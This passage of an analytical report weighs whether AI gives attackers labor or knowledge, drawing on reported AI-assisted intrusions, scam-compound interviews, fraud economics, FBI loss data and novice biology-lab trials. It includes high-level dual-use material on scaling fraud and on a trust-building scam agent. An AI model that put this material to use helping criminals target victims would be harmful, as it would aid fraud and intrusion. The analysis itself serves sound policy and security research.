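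The Russian case mainly shows a saving in labor. Spy agencies have long built their own tools and replaced them when defenders learned to recognize them. Each replacement used to take skilled people's time, so detection slowed an operation even if it did not stop it. In this case, AI agents did the work for the Russian operators, who already knew how to do it.

The criminal case is less clear. Anthropic says that operators often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to the AI. This suggests they lacked knowledge, but an experienced intruder can usually work out an unfamiliar system given enough time, while a novice might never do so. Anthropic describes these criminals as advanced, so the AI was probably saving them time on things they could have learned. Their skills were uneven, however, and one of them left parts of his own operation exposed.

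More autonomy did not always mean more harm. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. Across the cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them.

### Did AI close a gap in labor or in knowledge?

Anthropic's conclusion that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" fits the Russian operation well, but it is ambiguous as a summary of all the cases, partly because tools contain other people's knowledge. In the same passage, Anthropic says the overall effect of AI is to give attackers access to broader and deeper knowledge, which lets them work faster. Later, it describes the tasks that attackers delegated as labor and says AI reduces both the skill and the labor needed for each campaign.

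Readers can therefore draw different conclusions. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) summarizes the finding as the loss of state hackers' "skill advantage" over lone criminals, although Anthropic's own phrase referred to labor and tools.

Two other cases in the report involve people with fewer resources than a spy agency. The first is a Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates. Its agents searched for software flaws around the clock, even while the group's members were away, and one automated process produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Anthropic says that the supply of working attack code and of skilled people to use it used to limit cyber operations. The group's agents helped with both. But the group already had some expertise, since one of the students had interned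 at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

The second case is a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media organizations and think tanks. He gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable database of personal information about people connected to a political movement. He did alone what would normally take a team, so he clearly saved labor. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers, which would mean that he also gained knowledge. However, it gives no independent measure of his earlier skill, and an expert programmer with a political grievance might have left much the same record.

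Cheaper attacks can increase harm whether AI supplies missing knowledge or missing labor. Suppose that attacking a small company brings in $2,000 on average but takes $5,000 of skilled work. A rational criminal would leave it alone. If AI agents cut the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though it is no more likely to succeed and the payoff is no larger. Anthropic expects lower costs to encourage more attacks on victims that were previously not worth the effort.

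### Easy targets and hard ones

The clearest evidence about what an attacker lacked comes from a case where investigators found the attacker's notes. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18, 2026. Firewalls control traffic into and out of a network. Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services and left plans, victims' data and AI-written software on a publicly accessible server.

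The software was extensive enough to suggest a well-resourced development team. But the attacker also failed repeatedly, according to the notes. The AI's plans were technically accurate, yet the attacker struggled when a victim's network differed from the plan and could not work out why an attempt had failed. The attacker got in through weak passwords and other basic security lapses, and Amazon saw no sign of the attacker exploiting flaws in the firewalls themselves. When a network was well defended, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one.

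AWS concludes that the attacker's advantage was in efficiency and scale rather than skill. The attacker was still short of knowledge but could make up for that by trying more victims. As an invented example, suppose that 6 of every 100 organizations are so poorly defended that this attacker always gets in, and that the attacker has a 0.1% chance of breaking into each of the other 94.

| Change | Organizations tried | Expected break-ins |
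|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.1 |
| Ten times the chance against well-defended organizations | 100 | 6.9 |
| Ten times as many organizations tried | 1,000 | 61 |

A criminal who will accept any victim is limited by labor, even if the criminal knows very little. A spy who needs to get into one particular well-defended ministry gains nothing from trying a thousand other organizations, and would benefit far more from a tenfold improvement in skill. This is one reason people can disagree about what the same technology gives attackers.

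The AWS case is also limited evidence, because the attacker may have used AI badly and the failures date from early 2026. A few months later, RAND's agents solved test challenges without any hacking knowledge from the researcher in charge, so a similar attacker might now get further. Amazon's evidence is still stronger than most because it includes the attacker's failures and covers more than activity on one company's AI model.

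In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown software flaw. Knowledge of such flaws is among the scarcest in computer security. The criminals planned to use the code widely, but Google says its discovery may have prevented this. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably also interfered with the attack. This suggests that AI may have given them rare knowledge without making them competent enough to use it.

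### What shows up in breach statistics

Case studies can't show whether AI has changed cybercrime as a whole. Verizon has broader data, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate intrusions. Its researchers also examined how the 793 attackers banned by Anthropic had used Claude. The median attacker sought help with 15 techniques. Most of the help was with well-known methods, and the typical technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques that appeared in no more than one such program.

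Verizon concludes that AI's main effect so far has been to automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect. This saves labor, but AI may also be supplying knowledge, because a method well known to experts can still be beyond a novice. Verizon adds that AI puts these methods within reach of less sophisticated attackers. Few of the attackers in the analysis were using AI to obtain knowledge that was rare among hackers in general. The analysis relied on an existing catalog of techniques, so it could not identify entirely new ones.

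The breach data do not show a clear effect from AI-written phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or run malicious software. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods for getting into a network, but its share of breaches stayed at 16%. Better writing may not have made the messages much more successful against organizations. However, phishing breaches could also have increased without changing that share, if other breaches increased at the same rate.

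The share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. AI may have contributed, but defenders had also fallen behind. The median organization had to fix 16 flaws from the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, up from 11 a year earlier, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days. A shortage of labor among defenders can help attackers even if the attackers have gained no knowledge or labor themselves.

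Verizon also found signs that attackers had limited capacity before AI agents became common. Verizon and its partners used six years of data on about 1,000 flaws to estimate how often attackers returned to a flaw they had exploited before. The chance of another attack in the next month fell by about half after 30 days without one, by half again after 90 days, and by half again after about nine months. The attackers still knew how to exploit these flaws, and many organizations had not fixed them. Verizon suggests that attackers can maintain only so many attack programs and scans at once, a limit that AI could remove. Alternatively, the remaining victims may not have been worth attacking.

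Much of this crime requires no new discoveries, because there are already plenty of known ways to break into poorly maintained systems. Nearly half of the listed flaws that attackers had recently exploited were under almost daily attack, and about 80% of those had been public since before 2024.

The breaches in Verizon's data took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before most of the cases described here. The data can show that AI had not transformed cybercrime by then, but not what has happened since. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's announcement of the report, makes the bolder claim that AI is speeding up attacks "from months to hours". Verizon sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the change as dramatic.

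### Cybercrime as routine work

Criminals' conversations provide evidence independent of companies with something to sell. Hughes and colleagues, affiliated with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from underground forums between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of them closely and later added discussions up to July 2026.

They found that AI had mostly helped people who could already program. Forum users said they needed to know what to ask for and to recognize when the answer was wrong. Novices got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made attack software already circulating on the forums, since they could buy that software or download older programs for free.

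Many novices also wanted more than information. Hughes and colleagues argue that people join these communities partly for friendship and a sense of identity, and learn by taking part. The researchers therefore think commentators have exaggerated AI's role in teaching people to hack.

Much of the work in cybercrime has little to do with hacking. Criminals who sell attack services have to run servers, deal with customers and turn their proceeds into usable money. Hughes and colleagues identify automating this "boring" work as a major barrier to growth, and describe programming as a fairly marginal skill in comparison. Some groups already specialize in breaking in and others rent out the equipment for attacks, so a criminal can buy knowledge he lacks, but someone still has to do the routine work.

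This supports the view that labor is often scarcer than knowledge, but AI had done little to relieve the shortage by the end of 2025. On the forums, the researchers found almost no discussion of agents that could handle the logistics of cybercrime, and no market for them. They would have expected guides and services to appear if many people were using agents successfully.

Forum discussions are an incomplete record. The study did not cover state hackers or serious organized crime, and successful criminals have good reasons not to share their methods. People are also poor judges of how much a tool improves their productivity. The lack of forum posts about autonomous intrusions therefore does not contradict Anthropic's cases, which involved different people and mostly took place later.

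The forums did change after January 2026, when their users began to adopt Claude for programming in large numbers. Most used it for ordinary software that supported a criminal business, and some used agents for administrative tasks. Newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results without expertise. Those who could program found that everyone else had the same advantage, and many reported falling prices for software work. Hughes and colleagues describe a recurring kind of post in which someone announces finishing a project with AI, then complains that they can't make money from it. These people had enough knowledge and labor to build something but no way to profit from it.

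## Is fraud limited by skill at deception or by hours of conversation?

In many frauds, the victim sends the money willingly, so the scammer doesn't need to break in. The scammer has to find someone with savings, win their trust and keep it until the payment goes through. That takes skill at deception and can take weeks of messages. AI could ease either limit, since it can write more convincingly than a clumsy scammer and talk to thousands of people at once.

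The most detailed evidence comes from romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts a stranger online and then steers them toward a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025, and tested whether an AI agent could do the scammers' work.

### Inside the scam compounds

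Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. Criminal syndicates hold many of their workers in compounds in Southeast Asia and threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

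The scam has three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and pick out the promising ones. They then spend weeks or months building trust through daily conversation. Finally, a senior specialist takes over and persuades the victim to invest more and more, until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages of a scam. The other 13% handled the final stage, management, money laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87% of scam labor is systematized conversation that AI could easily take over. The figure comes from a single division, so it may not hold for other syndicates, and it counts people rather than hours or earnings.

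Most of these workers needed little skill of their own. Recruits with no experience learned from playbooks and scripts, and one trafficking victim from Malaysia described copying and pasting the dialogue. The training also covered how to give targets "emotional value". The syndicates had turned much of what they knew about deception into explicit knowledge that almost any recruit could use, but sending the daily messages still took hundreds of people.

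Skill at deception matters most in the final stage of the scam, which takes the least time. Insiders consistently said that syndicates reserve this stage for their most skilled people, who have to improvise and read a victim's emotions. A mistake at this point can waste weeks of work, as in Kremer's account of production in sequence.

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Some syndicates were testing ways for one worker to hold several AI-written conversations at once. Nobody described an agent that ran the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than AI.

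Translation is an exception to the general pattern, because it supplies knowledge that workers lacked. A worker could now use AI to write fluently to victims in Arabic, Spanish or French without speaking those languages. But for a syndicate that could already recruit people who spoke them, AI was another source of labor.

### Why scammers turn people away

The workers dropped people who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts. If conversation took no time, they would have little reason to give up on anyone. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explained the economics of this choice long before AI could hold a convincing conversation.

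Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was puzzled that emails promising a share of an African fortune so often mention Nigeria, which many people associate with scams. In one online collection, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. A more believable story would attract more replies, including some from people who would eventually pay. But the first email takes almost no work to send, whereas each reply starts a long correspondence, and people who grow suspicious and never pay waste the scammer's time. An absurd story drives most of them away at the start and leaves the most gullible.

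Suppose that a fraction *d* of people would pay if the scammer pursued them, that each of them brings a net gain of *G*, and that pursuing someone who doesn't pay costs *C*. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if:

*d* × *G* > (1 − *d*) × *C*, which is the same as *d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If one person in 100 would pay, a scammer profits from approaching everyone only if each success gains more than 99 times what each failure costs. Otherwise the scammer has to choose targets, and will sometimes choose badly. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. When the share of people who would pay falls from 10% to 1%, the number of victims falls about 24-fold rather than 10-fold, because the scammer also has to become much more selective.

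The cost of conversation also keeps out scammers with little money. Herley imagines a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each target and has a one-in-1,000 chance of success with each. He has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. If each attempt cost 20 cents, the same budget would cover 50,000 attempts and he could expect about 50 victims.

An invented example shows how cheaper conversation changes who is worth pursuing. Suppose that 100,000 people answer a scammer's first message and that every victim pays $2,000. The scammer can tell roughly how promising each person is:

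- 100 people have a 10% chance of paying.
- 2,000 people have a 1% chance.
- 20,000 people have a 0.1% chance.
- The other 77,900 have a 0.01% chance.

A conversation is worth having if the expected payment is greater than its cost.

| Cost of a conversation | People worth talking to | Expected victims | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100 | 10 | $15,000 |
| $50, with everyone twice as likely to pay | 100 | 20 | $35,000 |
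| $5 | 2,100 | 30 | $49,500 |
| $0.50 | 22,100 | 50 | $88,950 |

When the cost of talking to each person falls from $50 to 50 cents, a scammer can profitably talk to 221 times as many people, but only five times as many pay, because the extra people are harder to fool. Doubling the scammer's persuasiveness doubles the number of victims without making anyone else worth pursuing.

Persuasiveness still matters. In this example, making everyone ten times as likely to pay would produce more victims than cutting costs tenfold. But the best prospects already have a 10% chance of paying, which can rise at most tenfold, whereas the cost of a conversation could keep falling.

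If conversation takes scammers little labor, the messages people receive should also change. A scammer who has time to talk to skeptics has less reason to put them off with an absurd story, so believable approaches should become more common. Automated conversation would also weaken a defense that Herley recommends, which is to give scammers more false prospects. Some volunteers already do this by answering scam emails and keeping the sender talking. That wastes the time of a scammer who has to write every reply, but does little harm to one who uses an AI model.

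### Can an agent win someone's trust?

The example assumes that AI can hold these conversations about as well as a person. To test this, Gressel and colleagues had each volunteer text with two partners for a week. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other was a university employee with six hours of training. Both followed a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

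Twenty-two volunteers completed the study. About ten (46%) did what the agent asked, and about four (18%) did what the human asked. The volunteers also reported more trust in the agent than in the human (p = 0.007).

The difference in compliance is less certain than the difference in trust. Ten people complied with the agent and four with the human. In an exact test for paired answers, that difference is significant at the 5% level only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the agent. The human also recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app itself.

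The human partners had no experience of fraud, and Gressel and colleagues think real scammers would probably have done better, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than a professional scammer. The comparison is more relevant to the recruits who do most of the talking in the compounds, since they also work from a playbook after brief training.

Volunteers described the agent as a good listener and sent it most of their messages. Attentiveness is partly a skill, but it also takes time. Workers in the compounds manage dozens of conversations at once, so they can't give each victim much attention. An agent can, so it is hard to tell whether its advantage comes from better deception or more labor.

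Someone who installs a free app on a new friend's recommendation may still refuse to send that friend money, and victims of romance-baiting often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The study also lasted only a week, whereas real scams often go on for months, which gives an agent more time to contradict itself. Because the volunteers had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, the study couldn't measure how many strangers would have answered or kept talking.

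Other features of the study may have understated the danger. The volunteers came from a university community and its networks, and were probably more used to digital technology than typical victims. A syndicate also needs an agent only to build enough trust for a specialist to take over, and the experiment tested that more closely than it tested whether an agent could take someone's savings.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a much larger deployment. A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised the people on them as real, but about three-quarters of the profiles users saw belonged to AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages. If a person could write one message a minute for 12 hours a day, the same output would take about 230 people, which is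 close to the number who worked on conversation in the Myanmar division.

The studio still needed gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which helped convince users that everyone on the apps was real. Another AI model suggested replies for these workers to choose from.

This is strong evidence that AI can supply the hours of conversation. It also suggests that cost was becoming less of a barrier, since at least one business found it worthwhile to automate whole conversations. But the studio made its money by charging users to keep chatting, which is much easier than persuading someone to invest their savings. Anthropic gives no figure for users' losses.

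### What cheap conversation leaves scarce

In the Myanmar division, about 261 people worked on conversation and 39 did everything else. If AI took over all the conversation but the 39 could handle no more victims than before, the division would defraud the same number of people with far fewer staff. That might raise its profits without increasing the harm to victims.

To defraud more people, the syndicate would need more staff for the final stage and for laundering the proceeds. If it could retrain the other 261 workers to do this work equally well, it could handle about 7.7 times as many victims. But syndicates choose their most skilled people for these jobs, so automating conversation could shift the binding constraint from labor to skill at deception. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep control of the final stage even as AI takes over the earlier ones.

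Scammers also have to reach their victims, and phone companies, dating sites and social networks can block their messages. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the profiles they used to contact people often cost $70 to $100 each to set up. The dating-app studio depended on Apple and Google to carry its apps, and Anthropic gave both companies information about the studio. An AI model that writes better messages doesn't remove these obstacles.

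The proceeds then have to reach the criminals without a bank or the police stopping them. Herley points out that thieves can steal passwords by the million, but need to recruit and manage "mules" to empty the bank accounts. Some frauds even require someone to collect the payment, such as gold, in person. An AI agent might persuade a victim to buy the gold, but it can't pick it up. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists about 725 complaints about scams that used couriers to collect gold, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint.

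Large syndicates already have buildings, managers, protection from local authorities and ways to launder money. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years, and that authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. A newcomer with an AI agent has none of these resources, so automating conversation may help established syndicates more than it helps individuals.

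AI could also make the syndicates harder to stop. A compound that holds hundreds of captive workers is difficult to hide, and a raid can shut it down. If AI did most of the talking, a syndicate could spread its remaining staff across several countries, and raids would do less damage. But banks and cryptocurrency exchanges could still block payments. Thousands of people remain trapped in the compounds, and they may stay there for as long as their labor is cheaper than AI.

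### When the impostor has to do the job

North Korean operatives used Claude to hold remote jobs and earn money for the regime despite international sanctions. Unlike romance scammers, who only have to keep up a conversation, they had to do the work their employers expected, so they were limited by knowledge rather than hours. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that they could not code unaided or communicate professionally in English.

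A script is of limited use in a technical interview because the interviewer can ask something unexpected. Once the person is hired, a manager will eventually notice if the code doesn't work, and working more hours would not have helped someone who lacked the skill to do the job.

In 2025, the FBI recorded 691 employment complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of almost $13 million. It describes applicants who used fake voices in online interviews and says they usually seem to want access to a company's network rather than immediate theft. The recorded losses are a poor measure of the harm because an impostor may do far more damage later by stealing data.

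Language was also the missing knowledge in an espionage case in Anthropic's September 2026 report. An operator working in line with the Chinese government's aims wanted to recruit informants in Syria but did not know Arabic. Claude wrote messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in, which let the operator keep up the deception for several days.

### What the loss figures can show

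People reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, up 26% from 2024. Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. The largest source was cryptocurrency investment fraud, at $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes this fraud largely to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor.

The FBI also reported a separate total for complaints related to AI: $893 million in losses from 22,364 complaints.

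| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fraudulent payment requests to companies) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
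| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

These figures cover only complaints that mention AI, and the FBI warns that many victims of investment fraud don't realize how much AI the scammers used. The interviews with insiders also suggest an undercount. If ChatGPT is part of the daily routine in the compounds, AI probably played some part in far more than 7% of investment losses. But many of these scams would have succeeded without AI, so even an accurate count of the cases that involved it would not show how much harm it added.

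The totals also don't separate labor from skill. The FBI says that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly, which saves labor. They also use it to make fake videos of celebrities and executives, which few people could do before. Losses from both uses are counted in the same $632 million. Scams that imitate the voice of a relative in distress depend more clearly on a new ability, and victims reported losing just over $5 million to them.

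Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025, while losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 15%. This is consistent with Herley's argument, since cheaper conversation could have led scammers to pursue people with less money, but it could also mean that more people with small losses decided to report them. A better test would compare the number of conversations scammers start per victim before and after they adopt AI. Messaging services and AI companies may be able to count the conversations, but they would need help from banks or the police to find out which ones ended in a payment.

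## Does AI advice let untrained people do laboratory biology?

A novice who gets laboratory advice from AI still has to understand it, carry it out by hand and often wait days to find out whether it worked, whereas a scammer can have AI hold his conversations for him. In February 2026, two research groups published studies of how much AI helps novices in biology, using many of the same models. In one, novices with AI did far better on written problems than novices without it. In the other, AI made no clear difference to how many novices finished their laboratory work.

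### Written problems

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight benchmarks, which are standard problem sets for measuring what AI models can do. The novices used either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

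AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. It multiplied their odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, which confuses odds with accuracy. Novices with AI outperformed controls on seven of the eight benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that experts had taken, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

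These were hard problems, and novices with AI still got more than four out of five wrong. They were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for novices without AI. In a laboratory, such overconfidence could lead someone to spend a week acting on a wrong answer.

On the eighth benchmark, the researchers gave everyone the published paper behind the problems. Novices without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI's advantage disappeared because nobody had to search for the key source. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other benchmarks may have come from finding explicit, published knowledge. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions on this benchmark, and the models refused some requests.

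Models working alone often beat the novices using them. On one benchmark, the best model scored 60% alone, while novices with AI averaged 42%. The novices must have asked poor questions, rejected good answers or both. Refusals don't seem to have held them back much, since about 90% reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a similar result for a task closer to laboratory work. Non-experts wrote instructions for a virology experiment, and those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute doesn't give the success rates behind this ratio. If 10% of the people without AI succeeded, the ratio would imply a success rate of about 34% with AI, and if half of them did, about 82%. People who can write feasible instructions may still be unable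 to follow them.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether novices could do the laboratory work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions.

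The tasks were harmless stand-ins for steps in building a virus from scratch. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants had to find their own instructions, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

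The models had no safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain why AI helped so little.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
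| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one significant result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had run only one test.

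AI helped most clearly with cell culture, which more than half of the novices without AI also managed, using the internet. Even perfect help could have raised the success rate there by a factor of only about 1.8. Fewer than one in five novices without AI succeeded at DNA assembly, so help could have raised that rate more than fivefold, but the AI group did slightly worse.

### Why so few completions settle so little

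Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. One more success in the AI group would have made the two completion rates almost equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The rate without AI was 6.6%, so this interval means AI could have cut it to less than 2% or raised it to about 17%.

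Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. Based on pilot work, they assumed that about 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it, or roughly 14 and 31 people. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling but fairly good evidence against the much larger effect that many experts had expected.

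The results favor AI more when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A few strong participants could therefore put their group ahead at many steps.

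The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that completions were rare. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

Multiplying that estimate across the stages would overstate the gain. A 1.42-fold gain at each of three independent stages would make overall success 2.9 times as likely, but the model's estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). One likely reason is that people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others. Across the two groups, 26 people assembled the DNA and 23 produced the virus. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about four people would be expected to have done both, but nine did. Part of this pattern arises because dropouts were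 counted as failing every task they had not completed.

In the chain models described earlier, multiplying novices' average success rates would underestimate how many can complete a whole sequence, because a few unusually able or persistent people do much better than average. AI did not seem to close the gap between them and everyone else. In cell culture, novices with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed, and the relationship was about as strong with AI as without it.

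### Why good test scores did not carry over

Hong and colleagues report that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but that the models frequently recommended the wrong materials for DNA assembly. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were no quicker to request the correct ones.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an account of this work, concludes that the models gave incorrect advice so often that a lack of tacit knowledge does not fully explain the small effect. Some participants may have been capable of the work but followed bad instructions.

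An expert might have noticed these mistakes. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete and don't know what to ask next. Their data fit this explanation, since people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lost confidence that it was helping them, while those without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

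Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Participants with AI could also send the models photographs of their work, but 40% never did. The AI Security Institute had found that by mid-2025 models could outperform experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from images, so many participants may have missed useful help. However, those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

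Benchmarks also leave out some of the difficulty of laboratory work. The person who writes a test question has already decided which facts matter, but a novice looking at a failed experiment has to work that out. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) similarly criticizes existing benchmarks for relying on charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Trained scientists seem to notice the difference too, since Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

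### Other novices at the bench

A small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had results that were more favorable to AI but much less certain. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The task took three days, and everyone who failed could try again.

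| | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If AI had no effect, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the study did not test what either group could do alone. That help may have hidden some of AI's benefit by helping participants without AI succeed when they would otherwise have failed.

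One person in each group passed every daily check but had no detectable protein at the end. Someone working alone, without the equipment to test the final product, might have believed they had succeeded. In biology, making something and checking whether it worked may require learning different skills, and a person can waste weeks continuing after a failure they haven't noticed.

The form of the advice also affected its usefulness. In preliminary work, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but they found it distracting and generally went back to reading text. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The model in the main study did not seem to have this problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

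The AI Security Institute says that in its internal studies, novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Active Site's results, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded at hard tasks, both with and without AI. The institute didn't publish the number of participants in these studies or the success rate of a group without AI, so its statement doesn't show how much AI contributed.

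The finding about heavier use differs from Active Site's, but neither is good evidence of cause and effect. Motivated people may ask more questions and work harder, which would make AI look more useful than it is. The bias could also run the other way, if people ask more questions because they are struggling. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning some participants to extra training in how to use the models.

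### What were the novices short of?

Active Site gave novices a fully equipped laboratory, the materials and 156 hours to use them. This removed several obstacles a real attacker would face, so the trial mainly tested whether novices could understand the work and do it with their hands. Since 94% of them did not complete the core sequence, most must have lacked enough understanding, manual skill or both, and AI from mid-2025 did not reliably make up for what they lacked.

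The tasks seem to have been difficult for different reasons. Biologists often regard cell culture as a skill that people need to learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices taught themselves from the internet. In DNA assembly, choosing the right materials depends on explicit knowledge, and the models often got it wrong. A person who chooses the wrong materials will fail however skilled they are at the bench. Some failures that looked like a lack of bench skill may therefore have been caused by a lack of correct information.

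Lack of time may also have held participants back. Those with AI generally got further, and some might have finished with another month. The researchers didn't allow anyone to study outside the sessions, but a determined attacker could. As with the hacking trials, giving some novices much longer, perhaps six months, would help show whether they had lacked time.

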